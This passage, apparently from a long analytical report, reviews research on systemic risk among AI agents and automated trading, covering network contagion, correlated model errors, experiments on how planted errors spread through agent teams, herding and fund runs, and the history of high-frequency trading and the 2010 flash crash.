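When every bank is linked, a loss of 65 costs each of the nine others about 7, and all survive. Together the nine can bear a loss of up to 90, and full connection is the best arrangement up to that limit. A loss of 180 costs each of them 20, so they all fail. The two separate groups do worse with the loss of 65, but half of the system survives the loss of 180. The best degree of separation therefore depends on the size of the shock, which the designer of a market doesn't know beforehand.

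Spreading a financial loss across more banks helps in this result only because each bank then bears a smaller part of it. Errors in information don't divide this way. A hotel agent that publishes a wrong price to ten readers gives each of them the whole error. In an economy of AI agents, sharing therefore probably helps with unpaid bills and overloaded services, where many agents can each take a part, but not with false data.

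### Networks that need each other

Failures can also pass between networks of different kinds. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives the example of power stations and the computer servers that control them. When a station fails, the servers it powers shut down, and other stations controlled by those servers then fail too. An economy of agents has similar dependencies, since agents need a payment service to trade, and that service may itself use agents to check for fraud.

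*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2010, supplies the mathematics. Suppose two networks have the same number of nodes and random links, with an average of k links per node. Each node needs one particular partner in the other network. A random accident then leaves only a fraction p of the nodes in the first network. Let μ be the share of nodes still working when the failures stop. In a single network, a node works if it survived the accident and has a link to the main connected part, which gives

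μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ)).

When there are two networks, the node's partner must also have a link to the main part of its own network. That condition contributes the same factor again:

μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))².

This small change makes the collapse abrupt. In the single network, μ shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/k. In the coupled pair, μ is still about 1.256/k when p is just above about 2.455/k, but below that point the equation's only solution is zero. With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until 75 per cent of its nodes are gone. The coupled pair fails after losing about 39 per cent, and about 31 per cent of nodes are still working just before it fails.

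Such a collapse could mislead an observer because it slows down before it is complete. If the accident removes 40 per cent of the nodes in the first network, failures pass back and forth, and the working share falls from 60 per cent to 53, 43, 39, 36 and 34. Each loss after the second is smaller than the one before, but the system has no stable level above zero, so eventually everything fails.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that coupling networks reverses a common rule of robust design. A wide spread in the number of links per node, with a few hubs and many minor nodes, protects a single network against random failures but makes coupled networks more vulnerable to them. These results are exact only for very large random networks in which every node has a partner. In 2010 Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed that the abrupt collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can function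 without a partner, as a server with its own battery can. An engineer studying an agent economy therefore most needs to know how many agents have a fallback when the payment service or the cloud goes down, which can't be learned from the number of links between agents.

### Agents that make the same mistake

Agents can also fail together without passing anything on, if they share a flaw. Suppose n agents each estimate next month's demand for rooms. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², the average squared size of the error, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

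σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. If ρ is 0, a hundred agents reduce the variance to 1 per cent of a single agent's. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents reduce it to 55 per cent and a hundred to 50.5 per cent, and no number of agents gets it below 50 per cent. A very large group of correlated agents therefore reduces variance only as much as 1/ρ independent agents would, which is two in this case. This result is a theorem that needs no assumption about markets, though the value of ρ has to be determined empirically.

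In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that manage people's savings. One provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Another team estimated from trading simulations that about half of the variation in a model's views is common to all models. Kohli combines these figures with an assumption that 40 per cent of each agent's view reflects its client's circumstances. He calculates that millions of agents would have only as much diversity of opinion as about 2.0 independent investors. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise this only to 3.5, because different companies' models still partly agree.

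The risk of systemic failure depends on whether agents fail together, not only on how often each one fails. Suppose a thousand agents each malfunction on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, about one is out of order on a typical day, and ten at once practically never happens. If they are identical, all thousand fail together on about one day in a thousand. Both cases produce the same number of malfunctions in the long run. In the ten-contact network above, one agent in a hundred failing at the same time was enough to bring everything down. A flaw shared by a small minority could therefore cause a collapse that independent errors almost never would.

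A shared model can also do harm without an unexpected shock. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyse firms that choose among job applicants. They prove that a common algorithm can make the firms' choices worse overall even if it is more accurate than the method each firm would otherwise use by itself. This can happen because independent rankings contain different mistakes, so one firm can hire a good candidate whom another has overlooked. Whether a given market suffers this loss depends on how much more accurate the common algorithm is.

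Agents built on different models may still behave alike. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a theoretical result in which agents with nothing else in common move together because they all rely more on the crowd under stress. The extra risk comes from this shared change in how much they defer, rather than from a high level of deference. If real agents do this, a ρ measured on calm days would be too low for days of stress.

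### AI traders and price feedback

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine similarity with feedback. In their market, a share φ of investors trade on AI signals, whose errors have a common part governed by ρ. Prices also affect the real value of what is traded, with strength β. For example, a firm whose share price falls may have to pay more to borrow, which makes it worth less. Their main quantity is

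r = φρβ/λ′,

where λ′ is price impact, meaning how far an order of a given size moves the price. Losses in bad times are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − r), the same sum as for a cascade with R below 1.

Meng and Chen prove that without the feedback from prices to real values, shared errors make prices more volatile but do not multiply losses. This result is modest because it follows directly from the definition of r, which includes β as a factor. Their theorem about irreversibility is more substantial. If fund managers risk dismissal for standing out, a slight increase in that pressure can tip a mixed market into one dominated by AI. If people's own skill then fades, the pressure has to fall well below its earlier level before the market tips back. The theorem depends on the assumed career pressure and loss of skill. In the simulation, AI adoption rose from 10 per cent and levelled off at about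 40 per cent, so AI did not come to dominate the market.

The formula for r has a problem with price impact. Meng and Chen define impact as the inverse of market depth, so a deep market has low impact. In their equations, AI adoption lowers impact, which ought to mean a deeper market, but they describe it as a loss of depth. Because impact is in the denominator, the formula also implies that feedback is most dangerous where orders move prices least. Kohli's corresponding formula has impact in the numerator, which is easier to believe, because selling that barely moves the price gives other agents little reason to sell. The claim that danger accelerates as adoption grows rests on the falling impact, so it seems doubtful until someone resolves this problem.

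Meng and Chen put φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35. Losses in bad times would then be 18 to 54 per cent larger. These numbers are calibrated to real data, including the quarterly holdings of 10,957 American investment managers, but only loosely. Meng and Chen infer adoption partly from portfolios becoming more alike, which is what adoption is supposed to explain. The similarity of two average portfolios rose only from 0.089 to 0.100 after late 2016, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also concede that their method for estimating β cannot separate feedback from ordinary learning by investors. The range for losses is best read as the model's output for plausible inputs.

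They also simulated some remedies. Limiting how far institutions could rely on AI reduced volatility by 26 per cent, and capping the similarity of signals helped modestly. Slowing some of the traders made the worst outcomes worse, because the fast AI traders withdrew and the slow ones could not replace them.

### Automatic selling in managed savings

Kohli's model describes the agents' behaviour in more detail. Each client's agent forms a view of the market, proposes a portfolio, applies risk rules and trades. Half of the agents cut their clients' holdings when prices become volatile, and 30 per cent halve a client's holdings when that client has lost more than 15 per cent. The underlying price movements come from 8,312 days of real returns on twenty large American shares. The outcome measured is the five-day market fall that the agents themselves cause, taken at the size exceeded only 1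 per cent of the time.

In a simplified version of the model, a fall in price makes agents sell, which lowers the price further. Kohli proves that an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the further fall caused by each unit of fall. This κ plays the same role as R, and selling spirals without limit once it reaches 1. The full model instead assumes that price impact follows a square-root law, common in studies of trading, so each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. This limits cascades, and Kohli finds no tipping point in the range examined. The severe fall is 0.62 per cent when agents manage 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they manage 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent when they manage 15 per cent.

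Kohli also compared these agents with older automated advisers that have identical views but review each client once a month, on staggered dates. The always-on agents caused severe falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large. The two systems differ in several ways, including how often they check risk, how fast they trade and whether clients' attention to the news sets off trades, so the gap can't be attributed to speed alone. The estimate at a 5 per cent share is also imprecise, at 1.82 plus or minus 0.79.

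The tests of remedies separate these causes better because only the remedy changed between runs, while the price history, clients and views stayed the same. Agents managed 5 per cent of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the severe fall | Change in client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | 0% (±5) | +0.03 |
| More personal advice (80% of each view instead of 40%) | +6% (±3) | +0.41 |
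| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) | −0.02 |
| Cap on agents' daily trading once it passes a set level | −35% (±4) | 0.00 |
| Spread trades, different settings and cap together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 |

Slower trading helps, but varying the risk rules helps more, and adding providers does nothing to reduce market-wide falls. Kohli's explanation is that differing views mostly make agents sell one share to buy another, while the risk rules make them sell everything at once. Concentration among providers does matter if one provider makes an error. A false, pessimistic signal to the dominant provider's agents lowered the market by 1.05 per cent at its worst, compared with 0.19 per cent when the provider was one of ten equals. The risk from similar agents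 therefore depends on what they share. In this model, agents with different models but the same risk rule still sell together.

The feedback loop also contributes little. Kohli built an index to predict severe falls in 240 simulated economies, and it predicted them equally well without κ. Most of the damage comes from agents selling at the same moment (correlated behaviour) rather than from sales causing more sales (a cascade), so slowing the spread from agent to agent would not prevent it. However, this conclusion depends on the square-root law. When Kohli replaced it with impact proportional to sales and gave every agent the risk rules, the severe fall rose from 3.08 to 10.52 per cent as the agents' share grew from 5 to 20 per cent.

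His results also show that a proof about a simplified model can mislead. In that model, slowing trading by spreading it over time should help against rules triggered by volatility but not against rules triggered by losses. In the full model, slower trading helped more against loss rules, reducing the severe fall by 34 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for volatility rules. Volatility usually came from the market itself, and slower trading could not change that. Varying the settings reduced the severe fall by 65 per cent for volatility rules but had no clear effect for loss rules.

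The price history and the providers' market shares are measured, but the agents' share of the market is a guess, as Kohli acknowledges, because data on such trading do not yet exist at scale. His agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The model also leaves out traders who specialise in buying what the agents dump, which could soften the falls. The combined remedy reduced the severe fall by 59 to 70 per cent under each of 14 changes of assumption, but its benefit to clients did not hold up. I trust the ranking of the remedies more than the percentages. The ranking does not cover effects on innovation, since client welfare here means risk-adjusted investment returns.

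### A proposed optimum

In *Optimal Order of Multi-Agent and General Many-Body Systems*, Xia (2026) tries to put both sides of the tradeoff into one equation. Each agent has power, such as wealth, and a response that ranges from −1 (it always moves against the last change) to 1 (it always follows). W is the agents' total power. D, which Xia calls useful energy, is the sum of each agent's power multiplied by its response. D equals W if every agent always follows the last change, and is zero if followers and contrarians cancel out.

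Xia then looks for the best value of x = D/W. One of his objectives multiplies useful energy by the share of power that is not useful, which he calls entropy and treats as a source of stability. This amounts to maximizing x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5, so the best system by this measure has exactly half of its power aligned.

The 50 per cent optimum follows entirely from that choice of objective. Xia's equation makes growth proportional to x², so one could equally maximise x²(1 − x), which would make the optimum two thirds. Doubling the weight on stability, by maximising x(1 − x)², would make it one third. Xia says that objectives are subjective and that no single one is correct. He also offers broader versions that include volatility and agents' ability to change position, with weights the user has to choose.

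The tradeoff itself is also an assumption. Xia hypothesises that closer synchronisation raises output and, beyond some point, fragility. In his equations, x is also the fraction of one change that carries over into the next, which makes it a feedback ratio much like R. Agents gain wealth when they move in the same direction as the crowd. Growth and instability therefore rise together because Xia put the same variable into both. A speculative bubble, in which everyone buys because prices rose yesterday, would count as having perfectly useful energy. The paper contains no data and leaves the relationship between synchronisation and fragility to future research.

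## Laboratory tests of error and herding among AI agents

Mathematical models of cascades depend on how readily one agent adopts another's mistake and how similar different agents' errors are. Both have to be measured outside the model, which is hard to do with people. With an AI agent, an experimenter can repeat the same situation two hundred times and read every message the agent sends. Since 2025, researchers have run such experiments on small teams that share a task, larger networks of agents that see what others do, and simulated investors.

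### Teams with and without a checker

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single AI agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent works alone and a final step combines their answers. In a central team, a coordinating agent divides up the work, collects the results and checks them. In a discussing team, all the agents exchange messages with one another until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also send some messages directly to one another. The researchers tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so no team could do better just by using more computation.

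| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Central team | Discussing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in a building game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8 per cent in financial analysis means the rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Across all six sets of tasks and four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

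Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are separate. One agent can read news and regulations while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent had to go through these sources one at a time and covered too little of the material. In the building game Minecraft, the steps of a task depend on one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a central team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work. Messages between agents also use up the computation budget. Hybrid teams took 44 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, so they had much less computation for each turn.

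Independent teams did worst of the three in the table on every task, although they had the least coordination overhead. Each agent had only part of the budget, and nobody reviewed its work. The final step did not compare the answers or take a vote, so one agent's mistake went straight into the result. Kim and colleagues left out the averaging that normally makes separate estimates better than a single one, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. Independent agents with a vote might have done considerably better.

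The paper's best-known figures are its "error amplification" values of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for discussing teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for central teams. In the current version, these are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. They do not mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes. To compare failure rates, Kim and colleagues divide the share of tasks that a team fails by the share that a single agent fails, and they report a result of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply lower ratios overall, at 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the others. It is also unclear what the 17.2 measures, because they recorded no coordination failures in independent teams, which have nothing to coordinate. In their statistical analysis, amplification by itself had no detectable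 effect on success.

The rates of factual error are better evidence that checking helps. Teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6 per cent more. The clearest difference was in how often agents forgot something already established, which happened in 8.3 per cent of cases in central teams and 24.1 per cent in independent teams. But communication introduced a new kind of mistake, in which agents misunderstood a message or got in one another's way. The rate of these mistakes was 1.8 per cent in central teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

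Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task they examined in software repair and computer administration, although each combination rests on only 20 tasks. The wider statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests, because the shrinking benefit of extra agents was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers allowed for results on the same set of tasks resembling one another. The finding that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do better on remained reliable. If the 45 per cent threshold holds, extra agents will help on fewer tasks with each generation of models, because newer models can do more alone than the strongest ones in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

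The study also included a small test of variety, in which thirteen teams doing web research mixed models of different strength or from different companies. Mixed central teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams built entirely from the stronger model. Mixed discussing teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. Variety therefore did little for average success here. The comparison did not test whether mixed teams fail together less often, which matters more for systemic fragility.

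### How a planted error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one error in teams of three or four agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. The error, which they put in the first agent's instructions, was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it. They tested six popular software packages for building agent teams. Two pass work along a chain, two send everything through a central agent, and two let all agents read a shared conversation.

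In the chains, the share of agents relying on the error rose one step at a time. In teams with a central agent, the share jumped as soon as that agent accepted the error and passed it on. In the shared conversations, every agent had adopted the error within about three messages. By the end, the error had reached all the agents in five of the six packages and an average of 89.2 per cent in the sixth, which was a chain. Several teams included a reviewer, but the error still spread.

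Xie and colleagues measured the rate of spread in a separate test with five agents and a meaningless code word. In a shared conversation, an agent that had used the word passed it to each of the other four with a probability of about 0.37 per round. This gives about 1.5 new adoptions in the first round, so the spreading ratio R starts above 1. Agents that had adopted the word dropped it with a probability of only 0.025 per round, so agents that had not yet adopted it kept encountering it. Real errors might die out faster, because a code word is neither true nor false and agents have no reason to drop it.

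The researchers turn these rates into a warning rule. An error should grow if

βλ > δ,

where β is the probability of passing it along a link in one round and δ is the probability that an agent drops it. The network's shape enters through λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. In a shared conversation among five agents, each agent reads four others and λ is 4. In a one-way chain, λ is 0, because nothing an agent sends can ever come back to it. The rule therefore predicts that errors in a chain will not grow, yet the code word reached 92 per cent of the agents in one. The rule describes long-run growth in networks with loops, and a chain can fail from end to end without any. A designer who relied on it would pass some fragile systems as safe.

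The damage also depended on where the error entered. In the two packages with a central agent, an error that started with that agent spread to all the others. An error that started with an ordinary worker spread to only 15.9 per cent of agents in one package and 9.7 per cent in the other, because the central agent usually did not pass it on. Mistakes therefore do the most harm when they start with a coordinator, the same role that improves the work of Kim and colleagues' teams. Gai and Kapadia's banking networks were similarly robust yet fragile.

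Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them, which is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They count the rounds of contaminated work that accumulate before a correction, and found 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. The count would rise in the same way even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

The near-total spread of the planted notice probably overstates what an ordinary mistake would do, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. When the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it hardly ever reached the team's final product, except in one combination of package and task, where it did in 46.7 per cent of runs. When they made the claim look official, it reached the final product in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five packages and in 32 to 52 per cent in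 the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a central agent, but LangGraph let through almost every disguised claim, so how a package handles messages evidently matters as well as which agents are linked. An honest error, such as the hotel agent's misread currency, falls somewhere between the bare claim and the disguised one, because it isn't made to look official but arrives in the usual format from a source that is usually right.

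To stop the spread, Xie and colleagues added software that reads each message sent between agents. It splits the message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on those that match and sends contradictory ones back for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it either labels the remaining claims as unverified or looks them up. The researchers compared this method with asking each agent to review its own message before sending it.

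| Protection | Runs with a clean result | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Message checking, fastest setting | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Message checking, selective look-ups | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Message checking, all doubtful claims looked up | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

Self-review worked mainly against bare claims, and kept between 1 and 19 per cent of runs clean when the claims were disguised. Blocking false claims was essential. Software that identified them without blocking them left only 3.1 per cent of runs clean, compared with 2.2 per cent with no protection. Two rival methods stopped most errors but also most of the work, leaving a usable result in 11 and 16 per cent of runs.

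Most of the safety benefit in these figures comes from the setting that adds the least time. The strictest setting takes 45 per cent more time than that one and adds another five percentage points. But time per task does not measure innovation speed. The checker looked up doubtful claims in a reference collection that the researchers had built, and no such collection would contain a genuine discovery. A strict checker might therefore slow down new ideas more than routine work, but the experiment cannot show whether it does.

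### Networks of agents that watch one another

An economy would have far more agents than a team of four. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to share a short political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. Sharing a post is not an error, but a false rumour about a hotel or a bank could spread the same way.

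They first tested a single agent by asking the model the same question 200 times for each post and each combination of the number of contacts and the number who had shared it. The more contacts an agent had, the smaller the fraction needed to persuade it. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once 28 to 34 per cent of them had shared it, depending on the post, while an agent with 152 contacts needed only 8 to 12 per cent.

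This weakens the result from Watts's threshold model that dense networks resist cascades. At a fixed threshold of 30 per cent, an agent with 152 contacts would share only after 46 of them had. The measured agents needed only 12 to 18. Agents with 20 contacts needed six or seven, so extra links do raise the number of contacts that must share first, but by much less than Watts's model implies.

The content of the post could matter as much as the network, so whether the same agents on the same network are stable can depend on the message. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared, passed on a post about gun ownership with a probability of 0.82. For the other three posts, on migration and policing, the probability was at most 0.23. On a sparse network where agents averaged two contacts, the gun post reached about 73 per cent of agents after 1.6 per cent had started it, while the reach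 of the other posts grew gradually with the number of starters.

Baumann and Starnini then used the single-agent measurements to predict the cascades, including the point at which each would take off, and the predictions were mostly close. When they instead used an average response that ignored how many neighbours an agent had, they misjudged the final size by up to about half of the network. The full method worked partly because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two counts. Even so, the result suggests that a developer could find a dangerous tipping point before release by testing one agent thoroughly, provided that the tests vary the number of neighbours.

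In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested whether a group does better when its members can see more of what the others do. Ten copies of one small model played six games for 20 rounds each. The agents could not exchange messages, and the researchers varied only how many of the others' past choices each agent could see, from none to all.

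In one game, each of ten agents receives 20 points a round and chooses how many to put into a common pool. It keeps the rest and also receives half of the whole pool. If all ten put in everything, each ends the round with 100 points. An agent that puts in nothing while the others put in everything gets 110, and they get 90. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 20. Groups earned the most when agents could not see one another's choices at all. When agents had more information, they mainly copied low contributions. In a version where the pool pays out only if contributions reach a set level, total earnings fell from 3,628 with no information to 2,793 with full information, though they recovered temporarily at intermediate levels of information.

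More information also hurt in a game where agents wanted to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not crowded. It helped in a game where agents guessed a joint total and in one where an agent's trial of an unknown option informs everyone. It made no difference in a game where the group already cooperated almost perfectly. Ilami and Heydari conclude that observation spreads whatever the agents are inclined to do, so it is useful when that inclination serves the group. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is not yet established, because with three games of each kind, chance alone would produce a perfect separation one time in twenty.

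The discovery game and the pool game together come close to supporting the tradeoff claim, because links between agents sped up the search in the first and spread selfish behaviour in the second. But none of the six tests had agents search for something new while sharing a resource they could ruin.

Their other result counts against the view that modularity makes a system safe. They compared four ways of arranging 40 links, including two tight groups joined by a narrow bridge. In the three games where information did harm, this arrangement did worst, earning 13 to 33 per cent less than the best one. In the model of ten banks, by contrast, separate groups saved half of the system from a large loss. The difference probably lies in where the trouble started. The bank loss began in one place, so a barrier could contain it. In the games, every agent was tempted from the start to contribute nothing,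 so each group went wrong by itself, with little contact with agents that behaved differently. Ilami and Heydari favour a similar explanation but note that their four networks differ in too many ways to prove it.

### Runs on a fund

Investors can ruin a sound fund if enough of them withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how AI investors behave in this situation and summarised their working paper, *Ex Machina* (2026), in a European Central Bank research bulletin, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). They compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, updating their estimate of each action's payoff after every result.

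The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong and gave them no reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after the idea that someone burnt by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. An investor who stays may occasionally get nothing, while one who withdraws always gets a small payment. Each bad result lowers the program's estimate of the return from staying. Once it stops staying, it no longer gets the good results that would correct the estimate. The resulting run leaves every investor worse off. This looks more like correlated behaviour than herding, because each program could have learned to withdraw from its own results without following anyone.

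The language models never withdrew from a strong fund, but when the fund's health was middling, some withdrew and others stayed. Economic theory allows two outcomes in that range, since it makes sense to stay if everyone else stays and to leave if everyone else leaves. Although the models were identical and had the same instructions, they formed different expectations of one another and acted on them. By contrast, nearly all of the identical agents in He and colleagues' game opened at the centre of the map. Copies of one model seem to agree when a situation has an obvious answer and to differ when it does not, so using the same model does not by itself determine how similarly agents will act.

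The language models behaved more consistently when each received its own slightly inaccurate report of the fund's health instead of exact information. Their expectations moved closer together and they tended to act alike, because a report gives an agent a basis for guessing what the others will do. The Q-learning programs did not respond to such reports. Regulators should be careful about using these reports as a remedy, because investors who act alike may all stay or all leave. The reports make the outcome more predictable, which is valuable, but do not by themselves make a run less likely.

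### What simulated money leaves open

The losses in all of these experiments are simulated. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language models followed their instructions even when this lost them money. A model told to trade on momentum kept doing so as conditions changed. Depending on the mix of instructions, prices moved towards the shares' underlying value, formed bubbles or reacted too little to news. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might respond alike and make a market less stable, but the paper's main evidence is about the effect of instructions, with two agents that used the same model trading differently when given opposite instructions.

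The owners of real agents react to losses. A firm might switch off an agent that keeps losing money, which would stop some failures early. But if a thousand firms switched off their agents on the same afternoon, the shutdown could itself be the shock. The experiments include neither response, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the danger.

These experiments also provide little evidence about speed. Lopez-Lira's market runs in rounds because language models are too slow to handle orders as they arrive, and the other experiments also measure time in rounds or messages. None made agents faster while holding the pace of repair constant, the case where the arithmetic of R predicts trouble. Xie and colleagues' checker comes closest, but it adds protection and delay at the same time.

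The age and size of the models also limit the results. Both network studies relied on a single small model with about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A stronger model might question an outdated notice or see why everyone should pay into the pool, but it might also follow a trusted but mistaken instruction more faithfully. The fund experiment gives some reason to expect surprises from other models, since a run on the fund was certain with one type of AI, while agents of another type were split.

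In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank on a simulated financial market. Language models will manage portfolios there under the same conditions as managers that follow fixed rules, so that the partners can study what makes the models' decisions more or less alike over time. The project was still under way in June 2026, and its description reports no results. Because the market is simulated, the project can show when such managers would sell together, but not how their clients would react to the losses.

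## The record of automated trading

Financial markets are the longest-running case of fast software agents reacting to one another with real money at stake. In the 1990s, people on trading floors still handled most transactions. Programs have since taken over most of that work in shares, futures and currencies, and exchanges have kept detailed records of what the programs did. Automation made trading cheaper on ordinary days, but on a few days it went badly wrong, in several different ways.

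### Cheaper trading and better prices

A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share throughout the day. If it buys at £9.99 and sells at £10.01, the 2p difference is the spread, which other people pay to trade immediately. Part of the spread covers the market maker's losses to better-informed traders, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Spreads fell as trading became automated, but other things changed in the same years. In 2001, for example, American exchanges switched from pricing in sixteenths of a dollar to cents, which narrowed spreads by itself. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) isolates the effect of automation by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, specialists there published the best available prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the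 order book changed, which helped trading algorithms because they need fresh prices. It phased in the software a few stocks at a time, so researchers could compare stocks that had it with stocks that did not yet have it. In the shares of large companies, the software narrowed spreads and reduced adverse selection.

Quotes also became more informative, while trades contributed less to finding the right price, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011). Market makers were apparently using programs to adjust their quotes when news arrived, instead of learning about it by losing money to better-informed traders. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan reached a similar conclusion in 2014 from NASDAQ data, finding that the fast traders they studied mostly traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors.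 But these traders anticipated price changes by only a few seconds, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to build a factory.

The evidence that automation reduced trading costs is strong, at least for large companies in calm markets. Share prices were mostly rising in 2003, and an average spread is a poor guide to how many buyers there will be in a panic. The evidence linking automation to innovation is much weaker. Investors accept lower returns on assets they can sell easily, so cheaper trading should help firms raise money, including for new products, but none of these studies counts new products.

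### The race for microseconds

Suppose the price of American share futures jumps in Chicago while a market maker in London is still offering a related fund at the old price. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer, but other programs have detected the same jump and send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the first message to arrive wins, even if every program received the news at the same moment. Traders call buying at the old price in this way latency arbitrage, or sniping.

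Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often traders race each other to the same price. Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, because a failed order leaves no trace in the order book. They therefore obtained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015, including the replies telling traders they were too late. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel an offer at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

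The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Races accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The winner usually beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and in about 4 per cent of races the winning message had reached the exchange slightly later than a losing one. The average prize was about £2. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

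These small prizes come mostly from traders whose offers were out of date. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that racing costs other traders about £50 per million pounds traded, which is 17 per cent of the cost of trading immediately. Extrapolated to share markets worldwide, the prizes total about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how long a race may last. The worldwide figure is rough because it is based on nine weeks of trading at one exchange.

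Fast traders in Chicago behaved similarly. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied trading in early May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares. The 16 most active short-term trading accounts made 34 per cent of the purchases that accepted existing offers to sell. Their share was 58 per cent just before the lowest offer rose and 15 per cent just after.

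Some of the engineering in this race is new, including microwave links between cities and trading programs built into hardware. Its value to a firm comes mostly from trading ahead of rivals. If every firm doubled its speed, there would be as many races and winners as before, and prices would be correct a few microseconds earlier. Aquilina and colleagues also note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms began to measure the race in microseconds.

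So the early steps in automation produced large savings, and later gains in speed produced much smaller ones, if any. This undermines the idea that an economy must keep accepting more speed to keep benefiting. It could give up the last few microseconds and lose little. That might not make it safer, because the crashes described below took minutes, hours or days. But it might still help, because sniping hurts traders who leave standing offers, and those offers buffer the market against a sudden wave of orders.

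### The crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC, which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of their findings, which are detailed enough to reconstruct the crash fairly exactly.

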